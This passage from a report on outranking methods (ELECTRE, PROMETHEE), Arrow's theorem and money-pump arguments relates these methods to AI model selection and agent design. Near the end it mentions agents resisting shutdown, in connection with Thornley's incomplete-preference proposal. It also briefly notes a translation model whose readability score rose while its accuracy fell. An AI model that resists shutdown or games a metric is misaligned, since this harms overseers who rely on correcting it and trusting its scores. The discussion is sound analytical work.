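where $n$ is the number of models before the change. With 101 models, a gap above 0.02 is safe. But ten similar models added together could, in the worst case, overturn a gap of almost 0.2.

Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2025), in *Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality*, applied a stricter limit to five real datasets, with preference thresholds based on the spread of the scores. They could not rule out a reversal for 23% of cases in the Human Development Index and 65% in the World Happiness Index, with the other three datasets in between. Their text describes these percentages as shares of alternatives, but their table caption says shares of pairs. The limit also flags some cases that can never reverse, so the true percentages are probably lower.

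Net flows can hide how two alternatives compare directly. Suppose that in one problem, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, and neither A nor C is preferred to the other. In another, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 0.5. Both problems produce net flows of 0.25, 0 and −0.25 for A, B and C, so PROMETHEE II ranks A first and C last in each, even though C beats A directly in the second.

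Near-copies are common among embedding models. The study includes large, base and small versions of bilingual-embedding, several sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and Octen-Embedding-8B, which its developers fine-tuned from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues grouped datasets with correlations above 0.9 and kept one at random from each group to check whether similar datasets distorted the results. They did not do the same for similar models, though these can also affect PROMETHEE II rankings.

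Roland, De Smet and Verly studied deliberate manipulation of a simplified PROMETHEE II, known as the Copeland score. They devised a linear program that tests whether adding artificial alternatives can move a chosen alternative to first place. A company could try this on a leaderboard that accepts submissions from anyone by uploading weak models.

### Choosing one model

The study by Gjorgjevikj and colleagues is more useful for making a shortlist than for selecting a model, which they say it is not meant to do. If a model stays near the top under both the weighted sum and PROMETHEE II, its position probably doesn't depend on how the scores are combined. They recommend using at least these two methods because the two combine scores so differently. However, the developer should check the preference function, since a linear one with a high threshold would produce the same ranking as the weighted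 sum.

A model that fails badly on legal documents can still rank high by doing well on news articles. If the company needs legal search, it should set a minimum score on legal datasets and exclude the models that miss it before ranking the rest. It should do the same for speed and memory use, which the study leaves out. Adding speed as another criterion in PROMETHEE II would not be enough, because a model too slow to use could still come first.

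The developer can then remove near-copies from the list and run PROMETHEE I on the remaining models. If the two leading models are incomparable under PROMETHEE I, their PROMETHEE II order is a poor reason to choose one over the other. Testing both on a sample of the company's own documents and searches would be a better way to choose.

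## Use in public decisions and official indices

Outranking methods have a much longer record in public planning than in choosing AI models. Planners and researchers have used them to rank metro extensions, river projects and sites for radioactive waste. A developer considering these methods will want to know whether they led to good decisions.

### Counting the applications

Govindan and Jepsen (2016), in *ELECTRE*, reviewed 686 English-language journal articles on the ELECTRE methods and classed 544 of them as applications, across 13 fields. Natural resources and the environment was by far the largest field, and almost half of its papers were about water. Behzadian, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2010), in *PROMETHEE*, found 217 papers on the PROMETHEE methods, of which 195 were applications, and the environment was again the most popular subject.

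The topics vary widely. One study ranked 12 projects on the Austrian Danube, including several hydropower plants and a national park, on 33 criteria. Others assigned referees to Italian football matches and compared strawberry, vanilla and cacao puddings. Bouyssou lists real-world studies on nuclear waste in Belgium, school locations in France and navy officer promotions in Portugal.

These totals don't measure how many real decisions the methods influenced. Govindan and Jepsen count a paper as an application even if it only works through a numerical example or discusses how someone could apply the method. One paper in their review uses ELECTRE III to choose the site of a well on an imaginary circular island. For each paper, the review records the task, the version of ELECTRE and any other tools, but not whether anyone acted on the result. Behzadian and colleagues didn't record whether anyone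 acted on the results either.

Some problems also appear more than once. Three papers analyse the same 25 development plans for an American river basin. A study of irrigation in Spain that used both ELECTRE and PROMETHEE is in both reviews, so adding the two totals would count it twice. But both reviews leave out books and conference papers, and Govindan and Jepsen also leave out everything in French, the language of much of the early work. Neither would include a consultant's report to a city council. The count of applications could therefore be well above the number of real decisions, or it could miss many decisions that were never published in a journal.

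### Metro lines, waste and an incinerator

The clearest case of an organisation adopting an outranking method is the Paris public transport operator's choice of which metro stations to renovate. Govindan and Jepsen report that the operator adopted a procedure using ELECTRE III, which Roy and two colleagues described in 1986. The operator was to repeat the procedure every year, using seven criteria that covered passengers' views and its own goals and constraints. An organisation that uses a method routinely presumably finds it useful, which is better evidence than a single study by outside researchers. But it doesn't show that the operator chose better stations than its managers would have without the method.

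For the same operator, Roy and Hugonnard had already ranked 12 proposals to extend metro lines into the suburbs, using six criteria. They used ELECTRE IV, the only method in the family that needs no weights. This method could suit a public dispute in which the parties accept the same criteria but can't agree on how much each should count.

The method's ranking matched the planners' actual decisions well, but the match is hard to interpret. If the planners decided independently, the match suggests that the method captured their judgement, but the ranking didn't affect their decisions. If they followed the ranking, a match was guaranteed. The method could have improved the decisions only by leading the planners to choose differently, and someone would then have to show that the new choices were better.

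In Finland, Hokkanen and Salminen used ELECTRE III and IV to help two regions choose a municipal waste management system. They compared 11 systems in one region and 22 in the other, on eight criteria. An Italian district used ELECTRE III to look for sites for a waste disposal plant and an incinerator. The participants agreed on all the settings except the weights, which each person set individually. The analysts then plotted the results to estimate how far the group agreed. This is useful because people who disagree about the weights may still favour the same site.

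Behzadian and colleagues describe a two-step study of radioactive waste sites in Croatia. Exclusion criteria first removed unsuitable sites, and PROMETHEE II then ranked the rest. The first step mattered because PROMETHEE has no veto. They don't report what Croatia did with the ranking. Govindan and Jepsen's descriptions of the Finnish and Italian cases also end before anything was built.

Sometimes the analysis comes after the decision. In one paper, researchers applied five methods to a university's decision to stop sponsoring a sports programme. Their aim was to "illustrate the correctness" of that decision. An analyst who already knows the answer can adjust weights and thresholds until a method agrees with it, so such a study is weak evidence that the decision was right.

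### Running several methods on one problem

The choice of method would matter little if different methods usually recommended the same option. Govindan and Jepsen describe several studies that tested whether they do, including two of the papers on the American river basin. In 1982 Duckstein, Gershon and McAniff compared ELECTRE I and II with a method that uses value functions and with compromise programming, which looks for the plan closest to an imaginary ideal. They thought compromise programming suited the problem best. A year later, Gershon and Duckstein added a method from cooperative game theory and concluded that it made no sense to look for a single best method.

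Salminen, Hokkanen and Lahdelma returned to the two Finnish waste problems and added a location problem and a land-use problem. They compared ELECTRE III, PROMETHEE I and II, and SMART, a simple form of the weighted sum. They recommended that analysts use several methods if they can, and ELECTRE III if they can use only one. Guitouni and Martel pointed out a problem with such advice, which is that choosing a decision method is itself a decision with several criteria, so using a decision method to make it would be circular.

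Hajkowicz compared four methods, including a modified ELECTRE I, with people's unaided judgement in a 2007 study of environmental management that involved 55 decision makers and five ways of setting the weights. The methods' results often differed from the unaided decisions, but he still thought the methods could usefully inform such decisions. The differences don't show whether the methods or the people were wrong, since people may have overlooked a criterion or known something relevant that the criteria left out.

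There is less evidence about how easy the methods are to use. In a study of which sewers to repair first, Carriço and colleagues concluded that decision makers would find the results and settings of ELECTRE III easier to understand than those of ELECTRE TRI. This is a little surprising because a class such as "urgent" seems simpler than a ranking, though ELECTRE TRI also requires someone to set the profiles between classes.

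da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, ran 17 methods on ten invented countries. They scored each country on five indicators, from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best. A high score on carbon dioxide or materials means low emissions or low use. The table shows five of the countries and their ranks among all ten under four of the methods.

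| | A | C | D | E | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.68 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Materials | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Life expectancy | 1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Education | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Rank by simple average | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rank by weighted sum | 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Rank by PROMETHEE II | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
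| Rank by Copeland score | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Nine of the 17 methods ranked A first and five ranked E first. B and C each came first once, and the last method produced a four-way tie. The broad order varied less. A was in the top three under 16 methods, and country J was in the bottom three under all 17.

The split between A and E has more to do with weights than with methods. Four of the five methods that ranked E first gave 50% of the total weight to the two environmental indicators, and no method with that weighting ranked A first. With equal weights, those indicators have 40% of the total, and A's average is slightly higher than E's (0.856 to 0.854). A reader who saw only the 17 rankings might mistake this difference in weights for a difference in how the methods combine the scores.

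ELECTRE was not among the 17. If it were applied to this pair with half of the weight on the environment, A and E would each have half of the total weight in their favour. At a concordance level of 0.6, ELECTRE I would leave them incomparable, which seems a fair description of two countries whose order depends on a small change in the weights.

PROMETHEE II ranked Country I fifth of the ten countries, ahead of Country D, even though Country I has the worst life expectancy, education and income and Country D is not the worst on any indicator. Country I does best on the two indicators that carry half of the weight, which made up for its results on the rest.

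### Why agencies publish a single score

Governments and international bodies often combine indicators into a composite index, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. Staff of the European Commission, the OECD, the UN and national statistics offices helped write the 2026 review. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official index that uses ELECTRE or PROMETHEE, and say that both have been used mainly in academic work.

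Voting methods have had a little more success. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators includes two of them, and analysts use them to summarise collections of indicators such as the European Commission's Social Scoreboard. One country beats another if it does better on more indicators, and a country's Copeland score is the number of countries it beats minus the number that beat it. The Kemeny–Young method chooses the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons on single indicators. Both methods ignore how much better one country does than another, so they rank C sixth, although it is the worst of the ten countries on both environmental indicators.

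Agencies want an index that lets them follow progress, compare countries and explain the result briefly. A ranking is poor for following progress, because if every country improved equally, no rank would change. A score between fixed minimum and maximum values can rise for every country, and an agency can calculate it from one country's data alone. With PROMETHEE II, adding a country could cause a rank reversal, and the agency would have to explain to a government why its country had dropped a place when nothing there had changed.

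Methods that ask stakeholders for weights and vetoes also take a lot of effort and are hard to repeat regularly across many countries, according to Da Silva Vieira and colleagues. A metro operator can question its own managers once a year, but a global index would need governments with conflicting interests to agree on every threshold.

Some agencies have limited compensation while keeping a single number. The Human Development Index multiplies its three components and takes the cube root. With two components and a square root, a country scoring 0.5 on both would get 0.5, and so would a country scoring 1 and 0.25, although its average is higher. However, a zero on any component makes the index zero. In the ten-country example, countries C and I therefore tie for last place, which hides that one fails on the environment and the other on health, education and income.

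Official statistics use non-compensatory rules to classify people. The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts a person as poor if the weights of their deprivations add up to a set cutoff, regardless of how far they are above or below the line on any indicator. MR-Sort, the majority-rule version of ELECTRE TRI, assigns classes in the same way. The European Union's measure of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion is stricter. It includes anyone who meets at least one of three conditions, so doing well on the other two can't exclude them, much as if each condition had a veto. Neither rule seems to have come from ELECTRE, but both show that agencies will accept this kind of rule when it produces a headcount they can publish.

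Another option is to report the indicators separately. In 2026 a UN expert group on measuring progress beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators without an overall index, though it also called for work on a few headline figures. A dashboard requires no fixed trade-off between health and the environment, but readers have to weigh the 31 indicators themselves.

Indices can also change behaviour when governments treat them as targets. If the index is a weighted sum, a government can raise its score by improving whatever is easiest to improve, even if something else gets worse. Similarly, the readability score of the translation model described earlier rose while its accuracy fell. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues also advise against removing countries that miss a threshold, because a government might prefer being left out to being ranked low. They would give such countries the lowest score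 instead. Developers face the same choice in training, where deleting unsafe answers from the data means losing a chance to penalise the model for producing them.

### No correct answer to check against

Kadziński, Mieszkowski and colleagues (2015) write that ELECTRE has had "a considerable impact on human decisions", and refer readers to literature reviews. But wide use doesn't show that the decisions were better. If it did, it would strongly favor the weighted sum over ELECTRE, since some kind of average is the most common way to build an index.

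Recommendations from these methods are hard to test, mainly because there is seldom a correct answer to compare them with. Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius (2025) write in *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* that the field aims for recommendations consistent with the decision maker's preferences. A researcher could test that by asking whether the decision maker accepts the result. However, Figueira and colleagues expect preferences to develop during the analysis. If they do, the decision maker's approval is partly a result of the method being tested.

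A few applications have checkable answers. Govindan and Jepsen describe a study by Bergeron, Martel and Twarabimenye, who fitted ELECTRE TRI to 150 corporate loan applications that a loan officer had sorted by risk. They then tried it on 100 others, and the results suggested that it could outperform the officer. Li and Sun used a method based partly on ELECTRE III to predict financial distress, with data from 81 healthy and 81 distressed companies on the Shenzhen and Shanghai stock exchanges.

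In these cases, the criteria are evidence about a fact, such as whether a company will run into trouble. A method that weighs such evidence well can still be a poor guide to choosing between an incinerator site near a village and one near a wetland.

Researchers could compare measurable results of public decisions, such as cost overruns, lawsuits and delays, between authorities that used outranking and similar ones that used a weighted sum. The comparison would be difficult, because authorities that hire specialist analysts probably differ from the rest in other ways, and each makes few decisions of the same kind. The comparisons that Govindan and Jepsen describe in detail cover rankings and recommendations, not how the decisions turned out.

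### Letting the method choose

A person or a committee nearly always made the final choice and could ignore a ranking that looked odd. We therefore can't judge from these cases how well a method would do without people overseeing it.

A few studies in Govindan and Jepsen's review come closer to automation. Ramos and colleagues (2010) had software generate possible manoeuvres for a robot doing supply tasks in a kitchen, then used ELECTRE I and II and PROMETHEE I and II to choose among them. All four methods gave good results, similar to the choices a human operator would make. This shows that a machine can act on an outranking result without a person approving each step. The results are no evidence that vetoes helped, because PROMETHEE has none and also did well. Alkhawlani (2011) used ELECTRE I with fuzzy logic to decide when a device should switch wireless networks, but tested the idea only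 in simulation.

The yearly choice of metro stations resembles an AI system in a different way, because the operator settled its criteria in advance and applied them to new cases each time. But the operator had a year between rounds to notice a bad result and change the settings. An AI assistant could apply a badly chosen veto threshold to millions of requests before anyone checked the results.

AI developers could still easily copy some of the planners' habits. They could let each member of a panel set their own weights and check whether the choice changes, as in Italy. A system could also run two methods and ask a person when the results differ. Fichefet and colleagues suggested something similar in 1984 for identifying bacteria, accepting a result if ELECTRE II and a statistical model agreed. But if a plan's safety score is wrong, both methods will use the same wrong number, so agreement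 doesn't protect against bad scores.

Developers can also compare decision methods more directly than planners can. A city usually builds only one incinerator and never finds out how the other site would have turned out. A developer can train two copies of a model, one with a weighted sum and one with vetoes, give both the same thousands of tasks, and count how often each causes harm or fails to help.

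## Theorems about outranking and incomplete preferences

Training two models and comparing them shows which method works better, but not whether another method would avoid the faults of both. Economists have proved that no method can have certain combinations of properties. *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, 2008) reports that some writers concluded from these proofs that multi-criteria decision aiding is bound to fail. One of them was L. Gargaillo, in a 1982 reply to the study that ranked extensions to the Paris metro.

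Other critics say that outranking methods have no theoretical foundations, or that an agent that acts on incomplete preferences can suffer losses that a complete ranking would prevent.

### A cycle from three consistent criteria

Suppose an AI agent has drafted three plans and judges them on three equally weighted criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
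| Accuracy | C | A | B |

These are the orders that produced a circuit in ELECTRE I. Each criterion is consistent on its own, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time with two-thirds of the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits Condorcet with discovering such cycles in 1785.

The developer could remove the cycle by raising the concordance level above two-thirds, but all three plans would then be incomparable with one another. Four plans on four criteria can still form a cycle in which criteria holding three-quarters of the weight support each step. If no criterion has ties, a level above $(k-1)/k$ rules out cycles of $k$ plans, because no criterion can rank every plan in a loop ahead of the next one. An agent that compares 20 plans would need a level above 0.95 to rule out every cycle, which is close to requiring dominance.

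### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any way of combining rankings avoids this problem. He was thinking of voters, but Bouyssou and colleagues point out that the formal problem is nearly the same for criteria. His conditions then become:

| Condition | Meaning for criteria |
|---|---|
| Universality | The method accepts any combination of orders on the criteria |
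| Transitivity | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties |
| Unanimity | If $a$ is ahead of $b$ on every criterion, $a$ ranks above $b$ |
| Independence | The order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how each criterion orders those two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion decides every comparison in which it separates the alternatives |

Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are at least three alternatives and two or more criteria.

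The proof uses the cycle in the table. Suppose a method ranks A above B, as speed and accuracy do, although safety ranks B above A. The method must also place C. If it ranks C above B, it agrees with accuracy alone, since both other criteria rank B above C. If it doesn't, then B is at least as good as C, and since A is above B, A must be above C. Only speed ranks A above C. Either way, the method ranks one pair as a single criterion does and against all the others.

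Independence implies that the same criterion prevails whenever the criteria divide the same way over that pair. Unanimity and transitivity then extend that criterion's power to every pair. With more criteria, the argument starts from the full set, which always prevails because of unanimity, and shrinks the winning group until one criterion is left.

How much this matters for criteria depends on whether the conditions are still reasonable when applied to them. Non-dictatorship protects people's right to be heard, which criteria don't have. For example, a hospital might reasonably rank the safer option higher whenever two options differ in safety.

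Independence also prevents a method from using how far one option beats another. Arrow's reason was that nobody can say how strongly one person must prefer an option to make up for another person's opposite preference. A developer weighing helpfulness against safety has the same problem unless they can say how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. A developer who can say this can use a weighted sum, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

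However, independence also forbids a pair's order from depending on other alternatives. Bouyssou and colleagues think this condition matters more for criteria than for voters, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while the list of alternatives usually changes during an analysis. They add that, unlike in an election, a decision maker can often compare some pairs directly, and an analyst can use those judgements to settle the others.

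### Which condition each method gives up

| What the method gives up | Methods |
|---|---|
| Completeness: some pairs stay unranked | Dominance, ELECTRE I |
| Transitivity: the results may form a cycle | Majority voting, ELECTRE I |
| Independence from other alternatives | Borda, ELECTRE II, PROMETHEE II |
| Independence from the size of leads | Weighted sum |
| Non-dictatorship | Lexicographic order |

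ELECTRE I appears twice because its relation can be both incomplete and cyclic. Its vetoes also depend on how far one option leads another, but only on a single criterion at a time. PROMETHEE II generalises the Borda method, which explains why adding a copy of a losing assistant could change its winner. The weighted sum violates independence because giving X one more point of helpfulness put it ahead of Y, even though X was already more helpful and the order on every criterion stayed the same.

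The remaining condition is universality. Duncan Black showed that majority voting always has a winner if the alternatives lie along a line, such as answers ordered by length, and each criterion has an ideal point on that line and favours alternatives closer to it. A developer can seldom count on criteria having this structure.

Giving up only part of transitivity doesn't help much. Bouyssou and colleagues report that if a method keeps strict preference transitive but allows "neither is better" to be intransitive, the dictator is replaced by an oligarchy, a group of criteria that always prevails when its members agree and in which any member can block a strict preference. In their example, two criteria weigh 0.4 each and four weigh 0.05 each, and one alternative beats another only if the criteria in its favor have more than 0.7 of the weight. The two heavy criteria form the oligarchy, and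 the other four never affect the result. If the oligarchy includes every criterion, any of them can block a strict preference, and the method is little more decisive than dominance.

These vetoes are much stronger than the ones in ELECTRE I. A member of an oligarchy can block a verdict with any lead, however small, whereas the developer's safety veto requires a gap of more than four points.

Grading the comparisons doesn't avoid the problem either. ELECTRE III and PROMETHEE attach a number between 0 and 1 to each claim, written here as $R(a,b)$. One proposed version of transitivity for such numbers is

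$$R(a,c) \ge R(a,b) + R(b,c) - 1$$

In the cycle, A over B and B over C each have two-thirds support, so the formula requires at least one-third support for A over C. A has exactly one-third, so the condition does not rule out the cycle. A condition strong enough to rule out cycles brings back very unequal power among the criteria. The procedures that turn ELECTRE's pairwise results into a ranking therefore have to deal with cycles and gaps, and in Galway a losing site affected the winner at that stage.

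Arrow's theorem rules out a formula that produces a complete ranking from each criterion's ordering of the alternatives alone, with no dominant criterion and no influence from other alternatives on how any two are ranked. It does not show that multi-criteria analysis is futile. ELECTRE TRI partly avoids the difficulty by comparing each alternative with fixed profiles instead of with the other alternatives.

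### Preferences that only count criteria

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2006), in *Further results on concordance relations*, acknowledge that critics have often said outranking methods lack theoretical foundations. Value functions have had such foundations for decades, in the form of conditions on a person's comparisons that hold exactly when some sum of values would reproduce them. An analyst can therefore test whether a weighted sum suits a client by checking whether the client's comparisons meet these conditions, but outranking methods had no equivalent set of conditions.

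An early step came from Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*. Write $P(x,y)$ for the set of criteria on which $x$ is better than $y$, and $x \succ y$ for "$x$ is preferred to $y$". Preferences are non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense if

$$P(x,y) = P(z,w) \ \text{ and } \ P(y,x) = P(w,z) \quad \text{imply} \quad x \succ y \iff z \succ w$$

In other words, the comparison depends only on which criteria favor each option. Fishburn's sense of the word is narrower than the usual one because it excludes any use of how large an option's lead on a criterion is. It is also wider, because two less important criteria can together outweigh a more important one.

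The three assistants show how strict the condition is. X is ahead of both Y and Z on helpfulness, honesty and cost, and behind both on safety, so anyone with non-compensatory preferences who prefers X to Z must also prefer X to Y. ELECTRE I violates this condition because the safety veto stops X from outranking Y but lets it outrank Z. Fishburn's definition therefore covers the voting part of the method but excludes the veto.

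Fishburn also proved what happens if such preferences form a complete and transitive ranking. Provided each criterion has at least three levels, the ranking must be lexicographic. A small example shows why. Suppose a lead on safety exactly offsets a lead on helpfulness, and compare three assistants by their scores on safety and helpfulness, in that order:

- (1, 2) ties with (2, 0), since each leads on one criterion.
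- (2, 0) ties with (0, 1) for the same reason.
- (1, 2) must then tie with (0, 1), although it is better on both.

So when two criteria conflict, one always outweighs the other. Suppose safety beats helpfulness and also beats low cost, each taken alone. With scores listed in the order safety, helpfulness, low cost, (2, 1, 1) is better than (1, 2, 1), which is better than (0, 2, 2). By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) is better than (0, 2, 2), so a lead on safety outweighs leads on both other criteria together. The same reasoning extends to any number of criteria that safety beats individually, so safety takes absolute priority over all of them.

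The requirement of three levels matters because pass-or-fail criteria can produce a complete ranking without giving any criterion absolute priority. A developer can add up the weights of the criteria that each answer passes and rank the answers by their totals. The order of two answers then depends only on which criteria favour each. With finer scales, a developer who wants to keep this property has to choose between a lexicographic order and a relation with gaps, cycles or intransitive ties.

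### The axioms of Bouyssou and Pirlot

ELECTRE I can violate even a weaker version of Fishburn's condition, which lets a veto turn a preference into a tie but not reverse it. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008) explain why in *An axiomatic analysis of concordance-discordance relations*. Two alternatives may each lead on one criterion and outrank each other by votes alone. A veto on one of these criteria then breaks the tie in favour of the alternative that leads on it. In another pair with the same division of criteria, a veto on the other criterion breaks the tie the opposite way.

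They start instead from a general model that includes both the weighted sum and outranking:

$$x \succeq y \iff F\big(p_1(x_1,y_1), \dots, p_n(x_n,y_n)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $p_i$ measures the difference between two alternatives on criterion $i$, and it changes sign when the alternatives are swapped. The function $F$ combines these differences, and a larger difference in favour of $x$ never makes the overall comparison less favourable to $x$. In a weighted sum, $p_i$ is the weighted difference in scores and $F$ adds these differences.

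All of this can be tested from comparisons. Suppose a panel accepts that one assistant is at least as good as another, and the first scores 6 on safety against the second's 5. If we change those scores to 8 and 3, and the panel never withdraws its acceptance whatever the other scores are, then 8 against 3 is at least as favourable a difference as 6 against 5. The axioms use only differences defined in this way. For relations like that of ELECTRE I, they amount to four requirements, plus the trivial one that every alternative is at least as good as itself:

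- The panel's judgements put all differences on a criterion in order, from least to most favourable.
- If one lead is more favourable than another, the opposite shortfall is at least as unfavourable.
- All leads on a criterion have the same effect.
- All shortfalls on a criterion have the same effect, except those so large that they block the claim in every case.

Bouyssou and Pirlot proved that a relation meets these requirements exactly when some combination of votes and vetoes could have produced it. None of the requirements follows from the others. Without vetoes, the exception in the last requirement disappears, and each criterion distinguishes only a lead, a tie and a shortfall. The first two requirements also hold for a weighted sum. Outranking stands out within this model because it distinguishes so few sizes of difference. *A characterization of concordance relations* (Bouyssou and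 Pirlot, 2004) had already shown this for the case without vetoes.

A developer can use the axioms to test whether ELECTRE I suits a panel. Suppose the panel accepts one assistant over another when the first leads by five points on safety, but not when the lead is one point. If the panel treats a one-point lead as real in other comparisons, it is distinguishing two sizes of lead, and no setting of ELECTRE I can represent its judgements. The developer could treat larger leads as ties, but the method may then ignore differences that the panel notices.

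How much information this loses depends on the data. The verbal ratings in MARSAN ran from "bad" to "very good", and the sizes of the gaps between them were largely invented, so ignoring them loses little. But if one assistant makes ten errors per thousand answers and another makes a hundred, the size of the gap is real information, and the voting part of the method discards it.

The axioms do not guarantee that the winning groups of criteria come from weights, and they do not always determine a unique division between votes and vetoes. For example, if any shortfall on safety blocks a claim, an analyst can describe this as a veto or as a rule that every winning group must include safety.

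The axioms therefore only partly answer the charge that outranking methods lack foundations. They identify exactly the comparisons that some system of votes and vetoes could produce, a broad class that includes ELECTRE I, but that doesn't make those comparisons reasonable. Bouyssou and Pirlot also limit their results to the pairwise relation and don't cover ELECTRE III, PROMETHEE or the later steps that produce a ranking. In 2008 they had not yet tested whether people's judgements satisfy the axioms. They call the hope for a concordance method that is always transitive "somewhat chimeric", because requiring transitivity makes the criteria very unequal in importance.

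### Trading A-plus for B and B for A

Another argument for value functions concerns what happens when an agent acts on its preferences repeatedly. Suppose an agent prefers A-plus to A and finds B incomparable with both. A-plus might be assistant X, A might be the same assistant with an honesty score of 7.5 instead of 8, and B might be assistant Y, which the safety veto makes incomparable with either version of X.

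The agent starts with A-plus and may trade it for B, since B isn't worse. It may then trade B for A for the same reason. It now has A, although it could have kept A-plus. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could charge the agent to swap A for A-plus each time and repeat the process.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can't fall into this trap. If it thought A-plus and B were equally good, it would have to prefer B to A, so it would refuse the second exchange. This argument applies the small-improvement test from the beginning of the report to a series of trades.

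But the agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to make either trade. If it tosses a coin each time, it makes both about a quarter of the time. Cyclic preferences are worse, because the agent prefers each trade it is offered. Suppose the agent with the three plans gives speed, safety and accuracy 0.3 of the weight each and money the remaining 0.1, with a concordance level of 0.6. It has C, and a trader offers to swap it for B for a dollar. B has 0.6 of the weight in its favour and C has 0.4, so the agent pays. It pays another dollar for A and a third to get C back. A veto against losing more than $100 would not stop this, because the veto applies to each trade separately and each trade costs only a dollar.

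Outranking can also combine the two problems. With the settings used for ELECTRE I, X outranks Z and Z outranks W, but the safety veto makes X and W incomparable. An agent may exchange X for W because neither outranks the other. It then has a reason to exchange W for Z, because Z outranks W, and ends up with an assistant that X outranks. If preferences were transitive, X would have to be better than W, so the agent would not make the first exchange. A defence of incomplete preferences that assumes transitivity therefore does not automatically cover ELECTRE I.

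### Replies to the money pump

The simplest reply is to have the agent remember which options it has turned down. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, proposed in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After exchanging A-plus for B, it would refuse to exchange B for A. Refusing does not leave it worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

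With such a rule, two agents that have the same preferences and both hold B may respond differently to an offer of A if only one of them once had A-plus. Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. If that is right, the memory rule is irrational. Defenders of the rule can answer that people's earlier choices often matter to them, and that refusing A is permissible in any case.

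The rule works less well for outranking. The agent that went from X to W would have to refuse Z, which it prefers to W. With the three plans, an agent that started with C would pay for B and then refuse A, because C outranks A. It would end with C if it started with A, and with A if it started with B. The losses stop after one trade, but the final plan depends on the starting point, and the agent keeps refusing a plan that outranks the one it has.

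A memory rule also requires the agent to remember reliably which options it has given up. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh would have no record of what it gave up yesterday, and several copies of an agent would have to share their records. Developers would also have to decide when an old option stops counting. The rule as stated would require the agent to refuse A even if A-plus was a supplier that has since closed, which may leave the agent with nothing useful.

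An agent that knows which offers are coming can instead compare whole plans. It can keep A-plus, take B and stop, or take B and then A. The last plan is worse than the first, so the agent rules it out and commits to one of the others. The agent avoids the loss as long as it sticks to its plan.

An agent can instead accept a trade only if the new option is better. It then keeps A-plus and never takes B. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described such an agent in *Why Subagents?* (2019) as a committee in which every member can veto a trade. The committee can't be money-pumped, because each member's position only improves. But whoever chooses the starting point strongly influences the result.

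The committee can also miss joint gains. Suppose one trade would raise helpfulness by three points and lower safety by one, and another would raise safety by three and lower helpfulness by one. The committee rejects both, though together they would raise each score by two. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, argued that this gives the members reason to make agreements in advance, which would tend to make the committee's preferences complete. For example, if the members agreed to accept any trade that gained more points than it lost, they would have adopted an exchange rate of one to one.

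Sami Petersen replied the same year in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a formal rule for choosing among plans. He proved that agents following it avoid any plan that is worse than another available plan, even though their preferences remain incomplete. Another worry is that an agent that has given up A-plus behaves as if it preferred B to A, so after many trades it might behave as if it had ranked nearly everything.

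An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off for no benefit if it has no memory or foresight and chooses arbitrarily between incomparable options. Memory, planning or a bias towards what it already has can prevent this. Both sides of the debate accept this, but they still disagree about whether those remedies are rational and whether training or competition would remove the incompleteness anyway.

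The outcome matters for AI safety because some researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will come to act as if it maximised a single utility function. If incomplete preferences can be stable, that conclusion doesn't follow. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep agents from resisting shutdown. His agents would have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so they would have no reason to give anything up to change the timing.

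The money pump is therefore a reason to design the choice rule carefully, but it doesn't prove that every developer must supply exchange rates. The case against cyclic preferences is stronger than the case against incomplete ones, because the agent prefers each trade in a cycle. A developer who uses ELECTRE I for repeated decisions should check for cycles before worrying about incomparable options.

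### Eckersley's case for partly ordered objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that for some decisions a complete ranking is more dangerous than an incomplete one. His paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Its examples include autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, and software that allocates doctors' time.

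The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations like these:

| Population | Members and their welfare |
|---|---|
| Happy | A million people at 100 |
| Mixed | The same million at 101, and a very large number of others at 1 |
| Equal at 2 | As many people as in Mixed, all at 2 |
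| Equal at 3 | The same number again, all at 3 |

Here any welfare above zero means a life worth living, though at 3 only barely. Four plausible conditions produce a cycle:

- Making existing people happier and adding lives worth living does not make things worse, so Mixed is not worse than Happy.
- Equality can make up for a lower top, so Equal at 2 is at least as good as Mixed if the added group is large enough.
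- If everyone in one equal population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the first is better. Equal at 3 therefore beats Equal at 2.
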